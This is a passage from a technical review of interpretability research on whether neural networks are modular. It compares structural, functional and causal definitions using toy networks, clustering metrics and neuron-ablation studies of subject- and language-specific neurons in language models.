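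The two blocks are modular only by the structural definition. In the graph of the hidden units, all the connection strength lies inside the blocks, compared with half expected by chance, so Q is 0.5, the highest value possible with two groups. But removing either block halves both outputs, so the double-dissociation score is 0. The blocks do not specialise either. The unit $p_3$ and its twin in the other block both respond more to $x_1$ than to $x_2$.

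The same construction works for any network with linked hidden layers. If we place a copy beside the original and halve the weights from both to the output, the hidden graph has a Q of at least 0.5, whatever the original's structure. Q is lower if the graph includes the inputs and outputs, because both blocks connect to them. In the example, it falls to 0.22 if we assign one input and its output to each block.

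The two functions can still be separated, but the division between them cuts across the blocks. In each block's second layer, $x_1$ contributes the pattern (2, 1) to $p_3$ and $p_4$. Subtracting $x_1$ times this pattern from both blocks at once removes the first output and leaves the second intact.

Trained networks can come close to this case, as Béna and Goodman's digit recognisers did.

### Idle units

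A hidden unit that copies $x_1$ but has an outgoing weight of zero is perfectly selective for $x_1$. A classifier could read $x_1$ from the unit without error, but removing the unit does not change the network's output.

We can make the rotation network look specialised by adding 49 hidden units that copy $x_1$ and 49 that copy $x_2$, all with outgoing weights of zero. Now 98 of the 100 hidden units are perfectly selective, and their correlations form two clean groups. The outputs are unchanged, and the two unselective units still produce them. The network is therefore functionally modular if we judge units by their responses, but not if we judge them by their effects on the output. The two groups are not causally modular, because removing either one leaves the outputs unchanged.

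Whether the network counts as structurally modular depends on the arbitrary size of the idle units' incoming weights. If these weights are 1, dividing the whole graph into an $x_1$ half and an $x_2$ half gives a Q of about 0.47. If they are 0.001, the copies are a thousand times smaller but just as selective, and the same division gives a Q of only about 0.01.

Selective units in trained networks usually have some effect, but it can be smaller than their selectivity suggests. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most class-selective channels from a trained ResNet-50 image classifier did less damage than removing channels at random.

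Idle units can also mislead a researcher who intervenes on directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that reproduces a single input:

$$
(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\,h_1+2\,h_2+h_3=x .
$$

Here $h_1$ is idle, $h_2$ is dormant (always zero, although it would affect the output if it changed), and only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 2, and we replace the activation along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with its value for an input of 6. The hidden activations change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The intervention uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, while $h_3$ stays the same. The output becomes 6, exactly as it would for an input of 6, so the direction seems to carry the input even though the network normally uses only $h_3$.

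Makelov and colleagues concede that these labels are partly artificial in a linear toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can give the misleading direction the role of $h_3$. They therefore looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model should complete with whichever of two names has appeared only once. They replaced the activation along one learned direction in a feedforward layer with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing the whole layer's activation increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%.

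An effect larger than the whole layer's is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a direction is unfaithful to the model's computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than replacing the whole stream.

### Backup units

In the last network, two units copy $x_1$, two others copy $x_2$, and each output is the larger of its two copies. The weight graph has two disconnected parts and a Q of 0.5, and every unit is perfectly selective. But if the inputs are positive, we can remove any one unit without changing the outputs, as with the two edge-detecting chains. The double-dissociation score is 0 when we remove single units and 1 when we remove both copies of an input.

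The result also depends on the test inputs. If $x_1$ is −3 and we set one of its copies to zero, the output becomes the larger of 0 and −3. It changes from −3 to 0, so the ablation now reveals the unit's role.

To find such units, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components. This works here because if $x_1$ is 2 and we set one copy to 9, the output rises to 9.

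Mueller distinguishes this kind of redundancy from a backup that takes over only when the main component fails. By 2024, researchers had found such backups in language models, but not components that were each sufficient at the same time. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect. The network with a maximum is therefore more extreme than anything known in language models at that point.

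### The cases compared

| Network | Structural | Functional | Causal, by unit or block | Causal, by direction | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No | No | No | Yes | Choice of basis |
| Gating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gating |
| Duplication | Yes | No | No | Yes, across both blocks | Redundancy |
| Idle units (faint copies) | No | Yes, by response | No | Yes, in the two working units | Unused information |
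| Backup units | Yes | Yes | Not one at a time | Yes, across both copies | Redundancy |

Functions can be separated by direction in every row because each network has only two functions and enough dimensions to keep them apart. This would fail for three features in two neurons. Even where it works, the directions may be unrelated to the clusters or the specialised units, so anyone claiming causal modularity should specify which parts they removed.

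We can rotate the basis of a linear layer, duplicate a block or add units whose information goes unused, all without changing a network's outputs. We therefore cannot tell from its outputs which definitions of modularity the network meets. The answer depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produces.

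## Do clusters in the weights match clusters in function?

Hand-built networks show that clusters in the weights do not always match groups of units with different functions. Only experiments can show how often the two differ in trained networks. Some researchers find clusters in the weights and check what they do. Others train groups of units to do different jobs, then check whether the connections between the groups become weak.

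### Two groups that need to share one bit

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) provides the most controlled test, because the researchers set the clusters in their digit-recognition networks themselves instead of searching for them. In the final version of the study, each network has two groups of 25 units. Every unit connects to all the units in its own group, and a fraction $p$ of the possible links between the groups is present.

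The network has to output one group's digit if the two groups' digits are both odd or both even, and the other group's digit otherwise. Each group therefore only needs to recognise its own digit and send the other group one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. If clustered wiring is enough to produce a division of labour, it should do so here.

With $n$ units in each group, there are $2n^2$ links inside the groups and $2pn^2$ between them. The share inside is $1/(1+p)$, and we would expect half by chance, so

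$$
Q = \frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12 = \frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.
$$

The table shows how many links remain when Q is below its maximum of 0.5:

| Q | Share of possible cross-links | Links each way, groups of 25 | Links each way, groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 17.6% | 110 | 1,765 |
| 0.40 | 11.1% | 69 | 1,111 |
| 0.49 | 1.0% | 6 | 101 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

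- Probing: they froze the network and trained a new one to identify each digit from the activations of a single group.
- Ablation: they trained a new readout to identify the digits from both groups together, then masked one group and measured the loss for each digit.
- Correlation: they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a group's activations remained.

Each method scores how closely a group is tied to each digit, from 0 (chance) to 1. A group's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is half the difference between the two groups' specialisations. Suppose a probe on each group identifies that group's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 55%. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so these accuracies rescale to scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The groups' specialisations are then 0.4 and −0.4,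 and the network's is 0.4.

On all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In the 2021 version of the study, which used groups of 100 units and some different measures, two of the three measures rose only when Q exceeded about 0.49.

The number of links between groups helps explain this. At a Q of 0.4, two groups of 25 units have 69 links in each direction, although they need to exchange only one bit. Nothing in training discourages using the spare capacity, so information about each digit spreads into both groups. Q measures how sparse the links between groups are compared with those inside, not how much information they can carry. Groups of 100 units with the same Q have 16 times as many links between them.

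The three measures provide less evidence about causal modularity than the word "ablation" suggests. Béna and Goodman masked a group and tested a new readout, not the network's own answer. The test therefore shows where information about a digit is available, but not whether the network relies on it there. The measures also apply only to the two groups the researchers built. As in the duplication example, the functions might be separable along a division that cuts across both groups, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they could have missed such specialised structures.

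### When built-in clusters do specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the size of the network to find out what else specialisation requires. One condition is that the two parts of the task are separable. When the two digits were often the same, each group could predict the other digit from its own, and the groups did not specialise. The groups specialised more when each received letters from a different set instead of digits.

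Scarce resources also encourage specialisation. If each group receives only its own digit, the number of links between the groups affects specialisation most. If both groups receive both digits, group size matters more, and the groups begin to specialise when neither has enough units to recognise both. A narrow layer of five units between the groups and the output also increased specialisation.

The measures did not detect some divisions of labour. In one design, each group had its own output and the network used the more confident group's answer. One group often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding group could identify both digits, so the network scored low on specialisation, even though its groups had clearly different roles.

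Specialisation can also change while a network processes a single input. When the digits stayed the same, specialisation dropped as soon as well-connected groups began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, each time step brought new information and specialisation kept falling. When only one digit had appeared, both groups began to specialise in it. The wiring is the same at every step, so no fixed set of clusters could match these changes.

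### Importance and coherence

The other approach is to look for clusters that training has produced. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided image classifiers into clusters and tested whether each cluster handled an identifiable part of the task. They built one graph from the weights and another from the correlations between units' activations, and divided small networks into 16 clusters and large ones into 32. Because units at different depths tend to represent different things, they split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately.

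Each cluster was compared with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer, using two tests. A cluster is *important* if removing its units reduces the network's performance, and *coherent* if its units respond to the same feature of the input.

Ranking a cluster against its 19 controls gives a percentile, with low values for the most important or coherent clusters. If $p_i$ is the percentile of cluster $i$ and there are $n$ clusters, the Fisher statistic is

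$$
-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i .
$$

It averages 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups, and is higher if unusually many clusters rank near the top. A separate effect measure, the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all clusters, compares each cluster's result $x$ with the mean $\mu$ for its random groups. A value above 1 means that clusters tend to score higher than random groups, and a value of 1.05 would mean that a typical cluster scored about 10% higher.

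The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose five of ten clusters rank first among the 20 groups and the other five rank last. Their percentiles are 0.025 and 0.975, which gives a Fisher statistic of 1.86, well above chance. But if the first five are 50% more important than random groups and the rest 50% less important, the effect measure is only 0.93. A few unusually important clusters can therefore produce a significant result even when most clusters are no more important than random groups.

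More of the clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but on average they were not always more important than random groups. They were reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class label. The clusters therefore seem to reflect kinds of visual feature more than the classes the network has to tell apart.

Clusters from the weight graph and clusters from activations both passed these tests, but the weight-based result is more informative. Units whose activations rise and fall together tend to respond to the same features, so clustering by activations, unlike clustering by weights, partly guarantees coherence.

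Even so, neither test establishes causal modularity. Importance measures the loss in overall performance, which gives a damage matrix with only one column. An important cluster might therefore serve one function or all of them. The tests by Hod and colleagues support using weight clusters to find promising groups of units, but not the claim that the clusters divide the network by function.

### Training for separate clusters

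Clusters in the weights may fail to match functions because ordinary training leaves many strong links between clusters. Removing those links might separate their functions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues tested this idea in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025). They define clusterability as the share of the squared weights in a layer that lies inside clusters, so the expected value for $k$ equal clusters is $1/k$. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and divided into two clusters had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They call such clusters highly enmeshed.

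They then trained networks with an extra reward for clusterability. They assigned units to four clusters arbitrarily, because a better starting division gave no lasting advantage. A small transformer learned to add numbers perfectly with every component completely clustered, so strict separation does not always reduce performance.

The researchers switched off each cluster to test whether it was necessary for a task, and ran the network with only that cluster active in the layer to test whether it was sufficient. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters in a network trained without the extra reward also specialised in particular classes. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised in any type of question, with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse.

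GPT-2 was a partial exception. After ordinary fine-tuning, three or four of its clusters could each produce the right answer on many test items. After fine-tuning for clusterability, usually only one or two could. This suggests that clustering made the clusters less redundant, but it doesn't show that any cluster specialised in a recognisable kind of task.

Clustering did make the circuits for individual classes smaller. The researchers found the circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference. On average, these circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters, so deleting those connections cannot account for the difference. Clustering can therefore make a mechanism easier to study without giving each cluster its own task.

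The experiment is a limited test of specialisation because the reward applied to less than 0.4% of the parameters, and the rest of the network could mix information from all four clusters before and after the clustered layer. Dividing the whole network into clusters might have a stronger effect. Golechha and colleagues suggest another possibility, that they looked for tasks at the wrong level of detail.

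### Separate functions with weakly clustered weights

A network can also develop separate functions first. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* describes recurrent networks whose units are divided into two groups before training. During training, a second network estimates the mutual information between the groups' activities, which is how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The recurrent network learns its task while keeping the mutual information low, and the training does not assign either group a particular part of the task.

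In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits. In the other, it received the sum of two chaotic signals, generated by the Lorenz and Rössler equations, and had to separate them. The researchers computed Q for the preset groups twice, once from the correlations between units' activities and once from the weights:

| Task | Q from activity | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering two bits | 0.299 | 0.114 |
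| Separating two signals | 0.375 | 0.088 |

For two equal groups, the formula for Béna and Goodman's networks also works with average link strengths. A Q of 0.088 means that an average link between the groups is about 70% as strong as an average link inside one. The groups' activities were largely separate, but the weights alone would give only a faint sign of this functional division. The size of the gap between the two columns means little because they describe different kinds of matrix.

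Removing the L2 weight penalty provides better evidence that the two kinds of modularity can vary separately. In the signal task, this eliminated almost all the clustering in the weights (Q fell from 0.088 to 0.013), but the functional division remained (Q for activity stayed at 0.38).

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it seems. In 10 of the 20 networks trained on the memory task, Q for the weights was below 0.1. The researchers describe this as functional specialisation without structural separation, but in the example they examine, one group handled nearly all of the task for both bits and the other produced mostly noise. Because noise shares little information with anything else, the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the task. Runs like this one therefore lack functional modularity as well.

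The researchers also found that activity separated earlier in training than the weights did, and they suggest that functional specialisation drives structural change. But their training method favours that order because its penalty acts directly on activity. A penalty on links between the groups might well separate the weights first.

### Rare-token neurons

Some studies of language models seem to show specialised neurons that do not cluster. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) looked for neurons in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models that matter for predicting rare tokens. Liu mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in the model's error. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons had far more influence than the trend among the others would predict, but there was no such group for common tokens.

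Liu then built a graph linking these influential neurons by the correlations between their activations, and searched it for communities. In GPT-2 XL, Q was 0.11 for the neurons classed as excitatory, 0.07 for those classed as inhibitory, and 0.09 for random groups of the same size. In Pythia-410M, the values were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Liu concluded that the neurons do not form modules.

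The graph contains only correlations between activations, so this result is not direct evidence about clusters in the weights. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) links the neurons by mutual information, which is also a measure of activity. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connections to each other, so a test of the weights would have to compare their input and output weights.

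The test also measures whether the influential neurons split into smaller groups, when what matters is whether they belong together. Suppose 20 neurons always rise and fall together and are unrelated to every other neuron in the layer, which would make them an excellent functional module. In a graph of those 20 neurons alone, every link would be equally strong, so the best division would be a single group with a Q of zero. We should expect a low Q from one tight module as well as from 20 unrelated neurons.

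Other results from the same research favour a single module. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues counted how many independent patterns they needed to account for 95% of the variation in the neurons' activity. For the rare-token neurons in five models, they needed 72% to 81% as many patterns as there were neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups, so the rare-token neurons act together more than random neurons do. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) describe them as a subnetwork whose members are active together and tend not to be active with other neurons, which is close to a definition of a functional module.

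The evidence against a separate input pathway is better. Removing the single most influential attention head changed the activity of the rare-token neurons by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by more than 40%. These neurons therefore seem to receive their information from many shared heads. They may form a functional group, but they are not structurally isolated.

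### The brain and the cost of wiring

Some studies report a much closer match in the brain. Neuroscientists map the brain's structure from the nerve fibres between regions, and its functional organisation from which regions are active at the same time. In 2015, Ibai Diez and colleagues found a division of the human brain into modules that suited both maps. But they searched for a shared division, so their result doesn't show that the best division of each map would be the same. Béna and Goodman judge that the link between structure and function in the brain is not yet conclusively established.

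One reason to expect a closer match in the brain is that its connections use space and energy, and longer ones use more. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that the brain keeps the total length of its wiring close to the minimum. In an ordinary artificial network, units have no position, and a link between any two units in adjacent layers uses the same resources.

A penalty on connection length can affect a network in two ways. It can move units that exchange a lot of information closer together, which makes the modules easy to see on a map but doesn't change Q, because Q ignores position. It can also remove long connections that contribute little, which raises Q. If the functions need to exchange only a little information, the remaining clusters are then more likely to match them. A brain scan could therefore show compact regions with different functions mainly because of where the neurons are,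 even if the connections alone were only weakly clustered.

Wiring cost cannot fully explain modularity. The brain also maintains long-range connections and a densely linked set of hubs despite their wiring cost, presumably because they help it combine information. Artificial networks became modular when researchers gave their units positions in space and penalised long connections, but Béna and Goodman note that these experiments needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique. The L2 penalty in the signal-separation networks is simpler, since it discourages strong connections whatever their length. It helped the weights reflect an existing functional division but did not create that division.

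### Measuring the agreement between two divisions

To compare clusters in the weights with clusters in function, we need a score for how well two divisions of the same units agree. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of units. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that share a group in both divisions, $T_1$ and $T_2$ the numbers that share a group in each division, and $N$ the number of all pairs. If the divisions are unrelated, we expect $E = T_1T_2/N$ pairs to share a group in both. The index is

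$$
\text{ARI} = \frac{T-E}{\tfrac12(T_1+T_2)-E},
$$

which is 1 for identical divisions and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose the weights divide eight units into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and their functions divide them into {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}. Six of the eight units are in matching groups, but the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.13. Each division puts 12 of the 28 pairs of units together. Six pairs are together in both divisions, and we would expect 5.14 by chance. The index is the excess over chance, 0.86, divided by the largest possible excess, 6.86. With 800 units in the same proportions, it would be about 0.25.

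Normalised mutual information asks how much a unit's group in one division reveals about its group in the other:

$$
I_n = \frac{I(G;C)}{\tfrac12\,[H(G)+H(C)]}.
$$

Here $I(G;C)$ is the mutual information between divisions $G$ and $C$, and $H$ is the entropy of a division, meaning the uncertainty about which group a random unit belongs to. In the example, each entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.19 bits, so $I_n$ is 0.19.

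This score has no correction for chance, and small clusters inflate it. If we put each of the eight units in its own cluster, we learn nothing about function from the clusters, but each cluster still identifies a single unit and therefore its functional group. The mutual information is 1 bit, and the entropies of the functional groups and the clusters are 1 and 3 bits, so $I_n$ is 0.5, while the adjusted Rand index is 0.

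The signal-separation study used normalised mutual information to compare communities in the units' activity with the two preset groups. The score was 0.93 with the training penalty and 0.02 without it. This confirms that the penalty separated the intended groups, but the study did not compare the activity communities with communities in the weights.

Agreement can be misleading even after correcting for chance. If both methods tend to group units from the same layer, they will agree across the whole network even if they disagree about every unit within a layer. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing divisions within layers, as Hod and colleagues did with their random groups, and by repeating the comparison on an untrained network.

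### A decisive test for large language models

For large language models, weight clusters and function have been studied separately. Wang clustered the attention heads of GPT-2 small using only their weights. Han and colleagues found that ablating feedforward neurons in much larger models damaged some abilities more than others. A decisive test would apply both methods to the same components of the same models.

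Researchers would first divide the heads and neurons into groups using a measure like Wang's coupling coefficient. They would then ablate small batches of these components, test the model on a wide range of tasks, and regroup the components by the pattern of damage. They would use the adjusted Rand index to compare the two groupings within each layer, in both the trained model and an untrained copy.

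The score also needs a realistic upper limit, which the researchers could estimate by splitting the tasks into two halves and producing a functional division from each. The two divisions would not agree perfectly. If they agreed at 0.6, a score of 0.5 between weights and function would be nearly as good as anyone could expect. If they agreed at only 0.1, there would be no stable functional division to compare with the weights, so we could conclude nothing about the weights from a low score.

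The evidence for a match would be strong if the score came close to this limit in several model families but stayed near zero in their untrained copies, and if ablating whole weight clusters caused selective damage on new tasks. A score near zero would be evidence against a match if both clusterings were stable and the functional one still predicted ablation damage on new tasks. Weight clusters would then be a poor guide to what a language model's components do, at least for that method of building the graph.

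## Does a selective response show a separable part?

If clusters in the weights are an uncertain guide to function, a researcher can instead record activations and pick out the neurons that respond mostly to one kind of input. But selective neurons may not be separable parts. The idle units in the hand-built network were perfectly selective, yet removing them changed nothing. Two findings from 2026 about language models seem to conflict on this question.

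### Subjects and languages in three small models

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) divided text into four academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feedforward neurons.

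For each neuron $n$ and domain $d$, they computed the domain share

$$
\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}},
$$

where $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of the neuron's activation over all the tokens in that domain. With four domains, a neuron without any preference has a share of 25% in each. The threshold for strong selectivity was 60%. If the other three domains are equal, a neuron at this threshold is 4.5 times as active in its preferred domain as in any other.

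No neuron's share for any academic subject exceeded 60%, and for 99% of neurons the largest share was at most 38.8%. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy.

These results are compatible because a classifier can add up many tiny differences. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons is more active for biology than for history by 0.05 standard deviations, and the neurons vary independently. A classifier would identify the subject correctly 51% of the time from one neuron, but 99% of the time from the average of all 10,000. Decoding the subject therefore doesn't require specialised neurons, let alone neurons that the model needs for only one subject.

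For languages and code, about 1% of neurons passed the threshold. To see whether such neurons matter, Armstrong and colleagues ablated the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain, by setting them to zero. They first set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, since removing those harms everything. They also subtracted the damage caused by ablating equally many random neurons. The table shows the remaining rise in the model's prediction error, in nats:

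| Model | Neurons above 60% | Matching domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A rise of 1.82 nats means the probability a model gives the correct next token typically falls to about a sixth of its previous value. With a rise of 3.37 nats, it falls to about a twenty-ninth. The damage is almost entirely confined to the matching domain, which is strong evidence of causal modularity for these four kinds of text.

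### How far the null result for subjects goes

The damage matrices for subjects are not quite flat, although Armstrong and colleagues describe them that way. Ablating a subject's neurons reduced accuracy on that subject by 0.12 to 0.18 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and accuracy on other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. The loss was up to 2.4 times as large for the matching subject. Some of the damage was general, because ablating the neurons for elementary science reduced accuracy on all four subjects.

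The domain share also makes subject-specific neurons hard to find. Suppose a neuron's activation has an average size of 10 on biological terms and 1 on all other tokens. If biological terms make up 2% of the tokens in biology questions and never occur elsewhere, the neuron's average is 1.18 for biology and 1 for each of the other subjects, so its share is only 28%. A neuron that responds in the same way to Chinese tokens has a share of 75% if they make up 90% of the tokens in Chinese text, even though it is no more selective for its preferred tokens.

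The researchers also tested the two divisions differently. They measured how well the models predicted every token for languages and code, but only which answer letter the models preferred for subjects. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, which prepare the choice of the next token, so ablating the Chinese neurons may stop a model from producing Chinese words without removing its understanding of Chinese. Other neurons could similarly help produce biological vocabulary, but measuring only answer letters would not detect them. Measuring prediction error on biology and history texts would make the comparison fairer.

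Choosing neurons by their share of activity tends to produce separate sets whether or not the functions are separable, so the small overlap between the sets for different languages doesn't show that the functions are separable either. Any two language sets shared at most 0.3% of their combined neurons, compared with about 1% for two random sets of this size, but the sets for most pairs of subjects overlapped just as little.

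The null result concerns single neurons. Saha and colleagues found tasks that were separable by subspace even though ablating specialised units showed no dissociation.

### Code neurons and mathematics

A further test measured accuracy on 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17, 24 and 16 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did in the three models. The code neurons therefore contribute to more than code, which a damage matrix with only four columns could not show.

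With so few problems, each accuracy score has a standard error of about 4 points. The effect of the code neurons is too large to be due to this noise, but the smaller effects could be. In Qwen, ablating random neurons even raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless try to explain why ablating Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen's by only 1.3. They attribute the difference to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training, which they did not measure. One would expect Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, to have seen more of it than Llama.

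### The explanation from training data

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separable groups of neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some parameters that English hardly uses. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on either adjusts much the same parameters.

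This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training data. Languages also differ from subjects in grammar and in what the model has to produce, and the researchers measured damage to the two differently. Any of these differences might explain the result.

Grammar may be a counterexample to the "only where" part, because ordinary sentences contain both nouns and verbs. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, while disabling random neurons changed it in 3.6%. However, nouns and verbs are largely different tokens, and the result does not show that other abilities survived.

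### LAPE and CRANE

The evidence that some neurons serve particular languages goes back to Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts with how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language. It rescales these frequencies so that they add up to 1, giving $p'_k$ for language $k$, and computes

$$
\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k .
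$$

With seven languages, a neuron active equally often in all of them scores 1.95. One active on 90% of Chinese tokens but 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.57. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, and also required each to be active often in at least one language.

Ablating a language's neurons in LLaMA-2 raised prediction error mainly for that language. Another language model rated the 70-billion-parameter version's written answers from 1 to 10. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while ablating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were less separable. The score for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.01 when the Spanish neurons were ablated, and to 2.29 when the French ones were.

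Le and Li (2026) object in *CRANE* that neurons that are active when a model processes a language may not be necessary for processing it. Their method traces each output score backwards through the network and divides the credit for it among the neurons. It then selects neurons whose credit is concentrated in a few inputs for one language but not for the others. They tested both methods on LLaMA-2 7B, using multiple-choice questions in three languages.

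To score a set of neurons, let $\Delta$ be the loss of accuracy in the intended language, $\Delta'$ the largest loss in another language, and $S$ the original accuracy in the intended language. Their score is

$$
F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\Delta'}, \qquad R=\frac{\Delta}{S}.
$$

| Intended language | LAPE | CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
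| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |
| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

The LAPE neurons were mostly unnecessary for this test. Ablating them lowered accuracy in the intended language by at most 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy in Vietnamese rose slightly. But random neurons scored higher than LAPE in all three languages, and higher than CRANE in Chinese. Le and Li nevertheless state that CRANE scored highest throughout.

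The score can also be high when the damage is not selective. If a model is equally accurate in three languages and removing a set of neurons reduces its accuracy in all three to zero, then $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, which gives a score of 0.67, higher than any in the table. CRANE's best result, for Vietnamese, came from a loss of 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. CRANE therefore finds neurons that matter more for answering these questions than LAPE's do, but not neurons that serve only one language.

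Much of the dispute may come from the choice of test. Tang and colleagues measured prediction error and written answers, while Le and Li measured multiple-choice accuracy and written answers. A neuron can help a model write Vietnamese without helping it choose an answer to a Vietnamese question. Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activation, and their ablations greatly increased prediction error. The results for written answers still conflict, because Le and Li's score for Chinese rose slightly when they ablated the Chinese neurons that LAPE identified. They used a model a tenth the size of the one Tang and colleagues tested, which might explain the difference.

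The results also depend on the statistic used to select neurons. When Tang and colleagues used average activation instead of how often a neuron activates, ablating one language's neurons harmed other languages more. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, because counting how often they exceed zero discards information.

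Changing the method can reverse a finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that ablating Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, while ablating English neurons had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. Estimating the neurons' importance differently reversed this asymmetry.

### Subjects and kinds of reasoning

The null result for subjects seems to conflict with the selective damage that Han and colleagues found for language and several kinds of reasoning. But the two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

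| | Armstrong and colleagues, subjects | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion |
| Selection of neurons | Average activation | Attribution on pairs of problems |
| Neurons ablated | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value on the alternative problem |
| Matching loss divided by other losses | Up to 2.4 | 10.3 on average |

The replacement value is unlikely to be the main reason, because Han and colleagues also found selective damage with zero ablation.

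The fraction of neurons ablated explains part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio in the last row fell from 9.0 with 0.1% of neurons ablated to 4.7 with 1% and 2.6 with 5%. At 2%, we might expect a ratio between 2.6 and 4.7, not far above the 2.4 for subjects. However, Armstrong and colleagues also tried 0.5% and still found no clear difference between subjects, so ablating a smaller fraction may not reveal one.

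The effect of model size is harder to assess because the two studies tested models in size ranges that do not overlap. Among Han and colleagues' six models, selectivity did not rise steadily with size. The selectivity ratio was 6.1 at 24 billion parameters, 11.4 and 12.3 in two models with 32 billion, 6.4 at 70 billion and 8.5 at 123 billion. Armstrong and colleagues report that damage to the matching language grew with size, but their three models come from different families. In the largest, Chinese accounts for about 64% of the total damage across the four domains. The other three domains average 1.6 nats, less than the four-domain average in the smallest model.

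The method of selection probably matters more. With Han and colleagues' attribution scores, a neuron that is equally active in both versions of an arithmetic problem scores zero, even if the model cannot do arithmetic without it. Average activation gives such a neuron a high score because it is active throughout the subject. Average activation therefore tends to find neurons that respond to the topic, while attribution finds neurons that help determine the answer.

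Attribution may also find differences between subjects in a small model. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) applied it to Llama-2-7B and found distinct regions for academic subjects, while neurons for languages were more scattered. This result shows where the neurons are, but not whether ablating them causes selective damage.

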